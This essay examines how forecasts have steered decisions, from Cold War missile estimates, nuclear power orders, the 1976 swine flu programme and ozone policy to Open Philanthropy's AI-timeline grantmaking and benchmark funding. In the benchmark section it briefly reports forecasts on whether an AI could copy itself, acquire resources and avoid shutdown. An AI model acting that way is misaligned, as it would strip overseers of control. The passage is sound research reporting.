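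A 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, and it was slightly too high. A 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced by 2000 from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines" is harder to check. Muehlhauser asked whether a machine would count if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. The forecaster could have avoided this ambiguity by writing, "There is a 40% chance that by the end of 2000 a computer will have beaten the reigning world chess champion in a match under tournament rules." IBM's Deep Blue won such a match in 1997.

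Even a precise forecast can be hard to score. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the sources available later counted only those aged 15 and over. Naming a data source, and a substitute in case it disappears, would have helped. Forecasters should also make clear whether they are predicting a value in a given year or the year in which something first reaches that value. A 1978 forecast put the share of working-age Canadian women who would be employed in 1990 at 55.2%. The actual share was 58.5%, only about three points higher. But a study that Open Philanthropy commissioned treated every forecast as a prediction of the year a value would first be reached, and it marked this one wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

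If an event is too complicated to define, forecasters can name a judge and predict the verdict. Metaculus did this for a question on whether new nuclear technologies would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of excess heat by the end of 2018. It named two people to decide and three physicists to settle any disagreement. The method is expensive, and the judges may be unavailable when the question is due to be decided. But it suits AI milestones such as "automates most AI research", which are important because they cover so much.

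### Impact assessments and review clauses

Governments' version of the prediction table combines an impact assessment, which estimates what a proposed law will cost and achieve, with a review clause, which requires a report on the law by a certain date. However, assessments rarely give probabilities for their estimates, and reviewers don't always have to compare the law's results with those estimates. In the UK, for example, a 2015 act generally requires ministers to review new business regulations within five years. The review must state a regulation's objectives and assess how far it has achieved them, but an objective such as "improve safety" doesn't include a number that reviewers can check.

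The European Commission made measurable predictions in its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act. It expected 5–15% of AI applications to count as high-risk and estimated that compliance would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000 by 2025. In 2023, the German organisation appliedAI classified 106 company systems under the draft law and found that 18% were high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems in its sample was between 18% and 58%. The sample wasn't random, but the result suggests that the Commission's range was too low or the law's definition too vague to test it. Nobody can check the cost estimate for 2025 because the duties for high-risk systems didn't yet apply that year.

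The act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to publish an evaluation by August 2029 and every four years after that. The evaluation must cover matters such as penalties, the resources of national authorities and the number of companies entering the market. The act doesn't record what legislators expected on any of these matters, so readers in 2029 won't be able to tell from it whether the results are better or worse than predicted.

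Public AI programmes more often contain targets than forecasts. The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 recommended expanding the computing power available to public researchers at least twentyfold by 2030. Officials can check whether that happens, but a target includes no estimate of how likely it is to be met or what researchers would achieve with the extra computing power.

Evidence on how often governments check their predictions is discouraging. The National Audit Office's *Evaluating Government Spending* (2021) cites an official review of the UK's major projects, worth £432 billion. Only 8% of that spending had robust plans for evaluating its impact, and 64% had no evaluation arrangements. These figures cover projects rather than laws, and a plan doesn't guarantee an evaluation.

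Comparing forecasts with outcomes can be informative. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared predicted and actual costs for 28 regulations, most of them American. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 and too low for only three, partly because the regulations had less effect than expected. Their benefits may therefore have been overestimated too. A government that recorded only costs would have missed this possible shortfall and seen the results as good news.

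Officials could keep a better record of their forecasts for an AI law at little expense. If a law required developers to publish safety reports, the ministry could write, "We give an 80% chance that, by the end of 2028, at least nine of the ten largest developers on the public register will have published a complete report, as judged by the national audit office." Using an independent judge means officials would not score their own forecast. The forecast covers compliance, not how much harm the law prevents.

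### Good forecasts and good decisions

Accurate forecasts don't guarantee good decisions, partly because, as Prieto pointed out, an event's probability is unrelated to its importance. Suppose an investigator gives a 90% chance to each of ten events. The nine about hiring and meetings all happen, but the research doesn't work, which was the tenth. Her Brier score is 0.09, which is excellent, although she was wrong about the only event that justified the grant. Prieto also worried that investigators would aim for good scores at the expense of useful predictions, and reported that some colleagues saw little value in the exercise because it seemed disconnected from decisions.

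A sound grant can also fail. If the risk of obsolescence is 30%, the foundation in the opening example should choose the ten-year programme, but three in ten such programmes will still fail, so one failure is weak evidence that the decision was wrong. If the foundation made 20 independent grants like this and only seven succeeded, it should conclude that its forecasts were too optimistic. A failure rate of 65% is above the 60% threshold, so the two-year programme would have been the better choice.

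GiveWell now reviews some of its past grants in detail. Its *Looking Back to Give Better* reports that an early $17 million grant for cash incentives to vaccinate children in Nigeria was about twice as cost-effective as expected. A 2022 grant of about $65 million for chlorine dispensers reached only about a third as many users as expected, and GiveWell decided not to renew it. The grantee's routine monitoring had shown much higher use than independent surveys later found. Whether the original decision was a mistake depends on whether GiveWell could have discovered this discrepancy cheaply before it committed the money.

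Even a grant that meets its predictions may have made little difference. GiveWell spent $13 million on advising Tanzania's government about treating children with pneumonia, and the share of health facilities stocking the right antibiotic rose from about 48% to 90%. But the government was already working towards this, so an investigator who had correctly predicted 90% still wouldn't have known whether the grant was worth making. She would also have needed to record what she expected to happen without the grant, and to find a comparison, such as medicines the grant didn't target, whose stocks GiveWell found had risen more slowly.

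## Earlier cases of forecasts steering technology and risk policy

Few decisions about AI are old enough for anyone to trace a forecast to its consequences. This is easier with older decisions about technology and risk, because governments have opened their files and historians have interviewed the people involved. These records often show whether the credit or blame belongs to the forecast, to how officials passed it on, or to what they decided to do with it.

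### Counting Soviet missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That December, US intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960, the agencies forecast 140–200 launchers for mid-1961. Their September 1961 estimate was 10–25, and even that was somewhat high, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a set of internal papers.

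US intelligence agencies knew a lot about the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missile because they monitored its test flights, but very little about how many the Soviet Union was building. In a briefing he drafted in February 1961, the CIA's Sherman Kent called the evidence on numbers "fragmentary and equivocal" and wrote that the agencies would have given no numbers at all for a less important weapon. Because military planners needed numbers, the estimators assumed the large, steady build-up they thought the Soviet Union was capable of. They also reasoned that their failure to find missiles didn't show that there were none. The agencies later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better model.

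Each service's estimate matched its interests. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a history published by the CIA, reports that in 1960 the army and navy expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the air force expected about 200. A larger Soviet force would have strengthened the air force's claim on the defence budget. But the army and navy's figure was also at least twice the number found, so budget interests can't explain the whole error. British intelligence made better ICBM estimates from much the same raw evidence, which suggests that faulty assumptions contributed to the American error, along with the shortage of facts.

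The United States responded to the Soviet launches of 1957 by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. By 1961, and probably by 1959, it was ahead of the Soviet Union in ICBMs. Politicians had compared estimates of what the Soviet Union could build with what the United States planned to build, which made a Soviet lead look more certain than it was.

President Eisenhower also paid for better evidence. In February 1958 he approved the CIA's reconnaissance satellite, and its first fully successful flight, in August 1960, produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. Analysts needed another year of photographs to rule out a large Soviet missile force, because they had to check every place where missiles might be. The new estimate gave the government a basis for reorganising its weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963.

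The fault lay mainly in the forecast, but preparing for a large Soviet force was not absurd. A later estimate published by the State Department gave the Soviet Union 205–235 launchers in mid-1964. It therefore had a force of about the size feared for 1961 roughly three years later.

### Power stations and compound growth

US electricity demand grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972, and most utilities forecast demand by extending that trend. Growth then slowed to 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, examined the results in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of its 1984 report on nuclear power.

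A few percentage points of annual growth in demand make a large difference over the time it takes to plan and build a nuclear plant. If demand grows at a rate *g*, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about ten years at 7% and 35 years at 2%. The table shows how much generating capacity a system that needs 100 gigawatts (GW) today would need as demand grows. A typical large reactor produces slightly more than 1 GW.

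| Years ahead | Needed at 7% growth | Needed at 2% growth | Excess if planners expect 7% and get 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 GW | 110 GW | 27% |
| 10 | 197 GW | 122 GW | 61% |
| 20 | 387 GW | 149 GW | 160% |

The forecast error has an even larger effect on orders, because utilities order plants to cover the increase in demand. Over ten years, a planner who expects 7% growth orders 97 GW of new capacity when only 22 GW is needed. The order is more than four times the capacity needed, although the forecast of total demand is only 61% too high. Shorter construction times reduce the error, and coal plants took 40–50% fewer months to build than nuclear plants. AI forecasts that extend an exponential trend carry the same risk.

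American utilities cancelled about 110 GW of the 246 GW of nuclear capacity they had ordered. They had already spent almost $10 billion, in 1982 dollars, at 26 of the abandoned sites. Even after the cancellations, their average reserve margin, the amount by which planned capacity exceeds peak demand, rose from about 21% in 1973 to 33% in 1982.

The demand forecasts were only one cause of the cancellations. Nuclear plants due in the 1980s cost more than five times as much to build, in real terms, as those completed in 1971, while the cost of coal plants rose about threefold. Many utilities also had trouble borrowing. They would probably have cancelled some plants even if demand had kept growing at 7%.

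Utilities changed some plans quickly but revised their forecasts more slowly. By the end of September 1974 they had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. In 1977 they forecast that growth would average 5.7% a year over the next ten years. Their ten-year forecast fell to 4.0% in 1980, 3.0% in 1982 and 2.0% in 1988, according to figures reproduced by NREL, a US government energy laboratory. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, note that the industry had lowered its projected growth rate every year since 1974, and forecasters who can expect another reduction next year should include it in their current forecast.

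The utilities' forecasts were wrong partly because they misjudged prices. The real price of electricity rose by about 4% a year from 1970 to 1982, after falling for two decades, and simple trend lines didn't account for how this would affect customers. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* also attributes the errors to an unexpected economic slowdown. Energy forecasters outside the utilities made similar mistakes. According to a review from the National Academies Press, most expected the United States to use around 115 quads (quadrillion British thermal units) of energy in 1985, and even Amory Lovins, a leading advocate of limited growth, expected 90. Actual use was about 76.

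Reactor makers gained from high forecasts, but it is less clear that utilities did. By 1981 utility shares sold for 70% of book value on average, so issuing new shares to pay for a plant reduced the value of existing ones. Habit and poor methods therefore seem a better explanation for the later forecasts than self-interest. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the plant cancellations were sensible, given how uncertain demand and construction costs had become.

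### The 1976 swine flu programme

In January 1976, a type of flu virus normally found in pigs infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Thirteen men fell ill and one died, and blood tests suggested the virus had spread to hundreds more. It resembled the virus thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. By March, nobody had found any spread between people outside the base.

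In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) traced how the risk of swine flu seemed to grow as officials reported it up through the government. They wrote the study for the next administration's health secretary.

| Date | Source | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | Most members of the expert advisory committee, privately | 2–20% chance of a pandemic |
| March 13 | Memo by David Sencer, head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC) | "Strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
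| March 15 | Note from health secretary David Mathews to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |

The committee's members didn't tell one another their probabilities. They gave them to Neustadt and Fineberg more than a year later, after no pandemic had come, so hindsight may have lowered the figures. But nothing the committee had agreed supported Mathews's note. He had asked for the probability, and an official had told him it was "unknown". Mathews later said this made action inevitable, because no politician could explain to voters afterwards that he had ignored a risk of 2% or 5%.

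Congress provided $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, about 213 million people, against a pandemic that did not occur. Vaccinations began on October 1, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine. The program stopped on December 16 because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites an estimate of about ten extra cases per million vaccinations, which implies at least 400 in all.

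The programme could have been justified even if a pandemic was unlikely. At a 20% risk, spending $135 million was worthwhile if vaccination would prevent more than $675 million of damage in a pandemic. At a 2% risk, it had to prevent more than $6.75 billion, which is plausible for a severe pandemic but perhaps not for a mild one. These figures exclude the harm from side effects.

The decision's worst flaw was combining two choices with different deadlines. Manufacturers needed an answer within about two weeks, because they had just finished that year's vaccine and would otherwise slaughter the roosters they needed to produce more fertilised eggs. The government could have ordered the vaccine in March and decided later whether to inject it. Russell Alexander, a member of the committee, asked what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. Stockpiling would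 have avoided the cases of paralysis, though it would have saved at most a quarter of the money, since $100 million of the $134 million that Sencer first requested was for the vaccine itself.

Sencer's staff rejected stockpiling the vaccine because people need two weeks to become immune and air travellers could spread flu across the country faster than that. The programme's pace partly supports them. Sencer and Millar (2006) say in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that it reached 45 million people in ten weeks. At that rate, vaccinating everyone would have taken almost a year. But vaccination might have gone faster during an outbreak, since few people hurry to get a vaccine against a disease that nobody near them has. State officials who doubted the programme told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months if swine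 flu had reappeared.

In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest making mass vaccination depend on a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They also recommend writing down every assumption behind a decision, so officials can check later which still hold. The government reconsidered the programme in June and July, but it had never said what would lead it to change course, so President Ford had no stated reason to stop as long as a pandemic remained possible.

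The people involved had mixed motives. Some committee members hoped to demonstrate the value of preventive medicine, but one CDC official thought there was "nothing in this for CDC except trouble". Officials also expected more blame for leaving vaccine in a refrigerator during a pandemic than for giving it unnecessarily. Sencer and Millar still defended the programme 30 years later, arguing that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake, though they accepted that the decision to begin vaccination deserved "serious question and debate". They also wrote that the CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic, but Sencer's memo, which is better evidence than their recollection, mentions that pandemic and its death toll in its second numbered fact.

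### Ozone and a treaty that expected to change

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. According to Reason's sceptical account, *The Hole Story* (1992), they predicted a loss of 7–13% over the next century. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

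Estimates of eventual ozone loss changed repeatedly. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that a US National Academy of Sciences panel had raised its estimate from 7.5% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979, while a British government report described such calculations as of doubtful significance. The academy lowered its estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and to 2–4% in 1984. In 1985, British scientists reported that about 40% of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, which none of these forecasts had predicted.

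Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Projections of ozone loss strongly motivated the agreement, according to a review from the National Academies Press. In these projections, the world would lose about 1–2% of its ozone over 75 years if CFC use stayed level, and about 10% in less time if use grew by 3% a year. The two projections make the same assumptions about other gases and differ only in CFC use, so comparing them avoids the confounding that affects many forecasts of a policy's effect. However, the 3% growth rate was a guess, and it implied that CFC use would be about nine times as high after 75 years.

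The treaty did not depend on any of these numbers being right. It first required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. UNEP's *Article 6* requires the parties to assess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. Another article lets them change the controls based on the results. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. NOAA, the US agency that studies the atmosphere, says scientific assessments in 1988, 1989, 1991 and 1994 informed the changes.

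By the time of a 2006 assessment described in EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the air had fallen by 8–9% from its early-1990s peak, and global ozone levels had stopped declining. The drop in these chemicals is good evidence that the treaty worked. Nobody can check the forecast of a 10% ozone loss, because it assumed continued growth in CFC use, which didn't happen.

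The decision deserves more credit than the early forecasts, which were right about the direction of the change but unreliable about its size. CFC producers had an interest in low forecasts, at least until they had substitutes to sell. Regular assessments by international panels made it harder for any one company or government to choose the forecast that suited it.

### Two forecasts about AI

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess research on AI. Some researchers told him that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. His 1973 report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, concluded that the field had fallen far short of its promises. He pointed to the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must search as a problem gets larger. He expected industrial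 automation and computer models of the brain to progress over the next 25 years, but saw little future for the robotics research meant to connect them.

The council cut its support, and AI research in Britain survived mainly at a few universities. Lighthill's forecast for 2000 was more accurate than those of the researchers who had written to him. But slow progress over 25 years doesn't by itself justify cutting a small research programme's funding, since the work might produce results later or keep experts available. In 1983 Britain launched the Alvey programme, which put £350 million of public and private money into advanced computing, including AI.

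The forecast may also have mattered less than its fame suggests. In *What is science for?* (2020), the historian Jon Agar found that the council had given Lighthill early guidance on the apparently independent report. If the council already wanted to cut the field's funding, a more hopeful report might have changed little.

Alvey was partly a response to a ten-year project that Japan had begun in 1982 to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could take the lead in the computer industry. The same year, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started its Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed to produce a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. According to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002), DARPA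 spent about $1 billion on the initiative over ten years.

Japan's project ended in 1992 without the commercial success Americans had feared. The American programme didn't achieve machine intelligence, though it helped advance parallel computing. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's warning was wrong about Japan, and it probably did more to justify the American spending than to cause it, because DARPA's leaders already wanted a large computing programme and the Japanese threat helped them persuade Congress. Companies and researchers who hoped for contracts also gained from the alarm.

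### Reversibility, reviews and interests

| Case | Could the decision be reversed? | Review fixed in advance? | Who gained from the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | Partly, by cutting weapons programmes | No | High: air force, the president's opponents |
| Electricity | Yes, but at a cost that rose as construction went on | No | High: reactor makers |
| Swine flu | The programme could stop, but nobody could undo a vaccination | No | High: advocates of preventive medicine |
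| Ozone | Governments could change the controls, but CFCs stay in the air for decades | Yes, at least every four years | Low: CFC producers |
| Lighthill report | Slowly, because research teams had dispersed | No | Low: officials who wanted to cut the field |
| Fifth Generation | Yes, by ending funding | No | High: DARPA and its contractors |

The intelligence agencies and the electricity industry regularly published new forecasts, but no rule required anyone to reconsider a missile programme or a half-built reactor when the estimates changed. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, required new assessments and gave governments a way to act on them. Scheduled reviews are most useful while a plan can still be changed easily, as the earlier work on the value of information would suggest. A review in December 1976 could stop further swine flu vaccinations, but it came too late for the people who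 were already paralysed.

The risk of irreversible harm can also be a reason to act before forecasts agree. Governments could relax limits on CFCs if the danger turned out to be small, but they could not remove the gases once companies had released them. This favoured starting early with moderate controls.

The interests in the last column are a reason to check a forecast, but they don't show that it is wrong. Officials who wanted to cut AI research may have steered Lighthill, yet his doubts about the researchers' promises proved sound. The army and navy had less reason than the air force to exaggerate the number of Soviet missiles, but they also overestimated it.

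Nobody can calculate from these cases how often forecasts lead to good decisions. They are famous because something dramatic happened or failed to happen. If a sound forecast had led a utility to drop a bad project in 1965, there would have been no cancelled reactor to investigate and probably no book. Historians also know how each story ended, which makes the mistakes look more obvious than they were. To estimate a success rate, researchers would need to start with a complete list, such as every forecast one ministry received in a given year, and track what happened after each one.

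## How forecasts have moved philanthropic money

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has left an unusually full public record of how it acted on AI forecasts. It published its estimate of when powerful AI might arrive, explained how the estimate affected its priorities and reported many of the grants that followed.

### A forecast of at least 10%

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI" would arrive within 20 years. He defined this as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He considered the 10% figure only moderately robust but was highly confident that a thorough investigation would yield a probability of at least 1%.

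A survey of leading AI researchers had implied a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs by 2024 (using the median answer) or 2034 (using the mean). Karnofsky suspected that the respondents had answered off the cuff. He gave more weight to long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, AI researchers who were also close friends. These three and three other researchers listed the kinds of reasoning that AI still lacked. None of the problems on the list clearly required decades of trial and error or a large number of breakthroughs.

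Karnofsky announced in the same post that AI risk would be a major priority that year, so we can't tell from the date alone whether the forecast came before the decision. His explanation is better evidence of the forecast's influence. He wrote that without this view of timelines, AI risk would probably still have been one of the funder's causes, but a lower priority. In a second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that he had doubted whether safety research done at the time would apply to systems built much later, but that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years weakened this objection.

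This is the strongest kind of evidence in the ranking at the start, because the decision-maker explained at the time what he would have done with a different forecast. But he was writing to justify the decision to the public, and he never said at what probability he would have lowered the priority, so we can't tell whether a forecast of 5% would have changed his choice.

Open Philanthropy's interest in AI risk came before the published forecast. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a report by GiveWell, the charity evaluator where Open Philanthropy began, followed several years of informal discussion. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky listed AI risk among three topics on which his views had changed dramatically. Another was the promise of the effective altruism community, where many people already worried about AI. Those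 people may have influenced both the forecast and the decision. Karnofsky acknowledged the danger of an "echo chamber", and his team sought out sceptics and spoke to 25 of the 35 researchers it approached. A few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined.

At first the forecast affected staff time more than money. Open Philanthropy planned to spend more senior staff time on AI in 2016 than on any other cause, because it had few grants ready to make. That August it gave $5.6 million to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI. It later announced $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit (Open Philanthropy, 2017). That was $10 million a year, compared with the just over $100 million that Open Philanthropy's recommendations had moved in 2016, excluding gifts to GiveWell's top charities (Open Philanthropy, *San Francisco June 2017 Research Event*, 2017).

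The forecast came before both grants and probably made them more likely, since it was a reason to have staff look for such grants. Each grant also depended on judgments about the people and the institution. Amodei, one of the people behind the forecast, was working at OpenAI by the time of its grant, and so belonged to an organisation that benefited from the priority. This is a reason to want estimates from people with no such stake, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

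The forecast's definition also affected which grants qualified. Open Philanthropy explains in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that it chose governance projects for their likely effect on how transformative AI turns out, even when the grantees had other motives. A funder mainly worried about job losses in the 2020s would have chosen different projects, even with the same timeline.

### Reports with no decision attached

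From 2020, Open Philanthropy's staff published much more detailed forecasts. Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would match a human brain. Ajeya Cotra forecast when developers could afford to train AI that can do the hardest and most valuable human tasks. Tom Davidson later studied how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036, the end of Karnofsky's 20-year window, rose from about 15% in 2020 to 35% in 2022.

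These reports came at least four years after the decision to prioritise AI risk, so they can't have caused it. They may have influenced later budgets, but the only public evidence is that those budgets grew, which is weak evidence. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* summarises the reports without linking any of them to a spending decision, and says that the organisation has no "institutional view" on AI. Internal budget memos might show a stronger connection, but without them a reader can't tell whether Open Philanthropy changed any spending because Cotra's estimate more than doubled.

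### Shorter timelines and larger budgets

Timelines became a more explicit part of Coefficient Giving's reasoning in 2026. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026), Alexander Berger wrote that people with short AGI timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. For several years he had half expected progress to slow down, but it hadn't.

By then the technical AI safety team had already increased its giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger explained that increase differently, saying that better models had made safety experiments more practical, so the field lacked money and people rather than useful research ideas. He said the team had responded with a large call for proposals. He also warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

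It did. The table uses figures from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its AI figures cover more programmes than Berger's do.

| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and training new people | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

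The head of this work gave shorter timelines as her first reason for moving faster. Her own had shortened because of rapid progress in AI, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' growing revenue and her daily use of the technology. Her second reason was that new donors might soon bring much more money. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so she thought grants made now would prepare them to use that money well.

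In this case the change in timelines came before the decisions, and the person responsible for them said at the time that the two were connected. That is good evidence that forecasts contributed to the increase, but it doesn't show how much. She also thought most of the work was worth doing even if timelines were long.

The second reason, growth in donations, could account for a large share. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports Berger's rough estimate that new giving might reach about $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI go public and the new donors spend a tenth of their assets annually. The two reasons also share a cause, because rapid AI progress makes people expect transformative AI sooner and makes the owners of AI companies richer. A funder would therefore probably see timelines shorten and donations grow together, even if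 only one of them affected its budget.

Comparing programmes gives only weak evidence of whether short AI timelines drove the growth in AI safety funding. If timelines were the main cause, AI safety funding should have grown much faster than funding for other causes. It is on course to reach about six times its 2024 level, but biosecurity funding has already grown fivefold, and Coefficient Giving is also expanding its work on global health and farm animals. More money for every cause would explain this pattern, but so would short timelines, to the extent that AI makes biological attacks easier and gives funders a reason to spend on biosecurity too.

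The clearest sign that timelines mattered is how the funder changed its work. In 2025 it set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, which would have been hard to justify if its leaders had ruled that out. It has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for a new institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety.

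Coefficient Giving also pays for some of the evidence that shapes its timelines. Berger's letter cites a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Funders* page lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The money appears to be the first year of a three-year, $68 million renewal. A funder that relies on its own grantees for evidence should make sure they can report slow progress without losing funding. Epoch publishes its data, so others can check its findings for bias.

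### The call for better benchmarks

The clearest public case of a forecasting study affecting a grant programme involves the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022 the institute brought experts and superforecasters together to estimate catastrophic risks and try to persuade one another, and it published the results in 2023. That November, Open Philanthropy was inviting proposals for benchmarks that test AI agents on difficult real-world tasks. It closed the call in July 2024 after awarding $25 million in grants, and opened a broader one in February 2025.

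The institute's chief executive claims that the tournament partly inspired this call. By his account, participants expected AI to score close to the maximum on most existing benchmarks within a few years, after which the tests could no longer be used to tell models apart. He says their forecasts also showed that progress on these benchmarks wasn't what divided people who were worried about AI from people who weren't. According to him, Open Philanthropy told the institute that these findings had played a role.

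The funder's own text confirms the second part. In a footnote to the call, Open Philanthropy compared the most and least concerned thirds of the participants:

| | Most concerned third | Least concerned third |
|---|---|---|
| Median risk of extinction from AI by 2100 | 7.5% | 0.01% |
| Expected top score by 2030 on MATH, a set of competition problems | About 87% | About 87% |
| Expected top score by 2030 on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | About 89% | About 89% |

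The two groups' estimates of the risk differed 750-fold, but they expected the same test results, so learning those results would give neither group much reason to move towards the other's view. A follow-up study found that they disagreed about whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The median forecast was 28% among concerned participants and 1% among sceptics, and the sceptics expected to become more worried if evaluators did reach that conclusion. Open Philanthropy cited this as preliminary evidence that harder, more realistic tests could change minds.

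The funder didn't give saturation as a reason. If it had relied on the predicted dates, it would have relied on a mistake, because models reached both of the table's scores years before 2030. Its published argument depends only on the two groups agreeing with each other, which they did, even though both were wrong.

This citation is stronger evidence than most because the finding supports a step in the argument for the programme. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, also commented on a draft. The findings could have reached the funder that way, but his involvement could also explain the citation. The claim that the tournament helped inspire the programme still depends on the institute's account of what the funder told it.

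Open Philanthropy had other reasons to act. GPT-4 had surprised many people, and researchers on all sides increasingly agreed that existing tests were inadequate. The tournament probably strengthened the case and may have shaped the kind of benchmark the funder wanted, but nobody has shown that it led to the whole $25 million. The institute itself received $100,000 under the call to help build a benchmark of how well AI models forecast.

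### Whether forecasting itself deserves the money

In 2026 a former top-ranked user of Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that donors should stop funding forecasting. He estimated that the effective altruism community had spent nearly $100 million on it and could point to no decision that had demonstrably improved as a result. He contrasted this with other causes, whose results included hens freed from cages, lives saved from malaria and laws passed. He accepted that early grants had been reasonable bets, but thought that a funder who makes risky bets has to stop making the ones that don't work.

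He also thought the money kept coming because forecasting is an enjoyable game that lets people be right when others are wrong, so they can easily mistake it for useful work. If organisations valued forecasts highly, he argued, donors would mostly be paying teams to answer important questions, but they had paid for platforms and software instead.

His figure of $100 million is plausible but unconfirmed. A November 2025 copy of Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* gives a total of 31 grants worth more than $44 million. The funder closed its separate forecasting programme a few months later. The total excludes other donors and may exclude forecasting work that other Open Philanthropy programmes paid for. One grant round from another programme, described in Open Philanthropy's *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems*, spent $2 million, part of it on an expert panel.

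The critic wrongly listed the Swift Centre among the groups that had received millions, as its executive director pointed out in a reply. Most of its income came from organisations that paid it to inform their decisions. The director nevertheless agreed that forecasting had probably received too much money and that most of it had gone to the wrong things. He would keep a few hundred thousand dollars for core public platforms and put more effort into working directly with decision-makers, a service his centre sells.

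The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive defended the field at greater length, writing that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies, advised senior US national security officials and contributed to research at British and American agencies. He said he could not share most of the details for confidentiality reasons. His public examples included the benchmark call and citations in reports for policymakers, such as the *International AI Safety Report*. He thought critics should compare the institute with think tanks and research groups like Epoch, whose benefits are also spread out and hard to measure.

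He conceded that forecasting's impact had been "far from the dream" he had long had for it. He said typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and the institute hadn't yet identified which forecasters people should trust. It had recruited too few people who expect AI to transform the world soon, so it couldn't properly test their views against more conservative ones. It still had trouble fitting its forecasts of policies to what decision-makers needed. He was uncertain whether the research would have enough impact in future.

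Most of his examples are weak by the ranking of evidence, because the confidential ones rely on a forecaster's account of his own influence and many of the public ones are citations. The institute has shared its confidential cases with its funders, who can judge them better than the public can. It has also set itself targets for more prominent citations, but more citations wouldn't answer the critic, who asked about decisions.

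Both sides disclosed a stake in the debate. The chief executive's salary and the institute's funding depend on people valuing forecasting. The critic pointed out that he would gain status if forecasting were useful, because he had been so good at it. That makes his criticism somewhat more credible, but it doesn't put him in a good position to know what happens inside agencies and companies.

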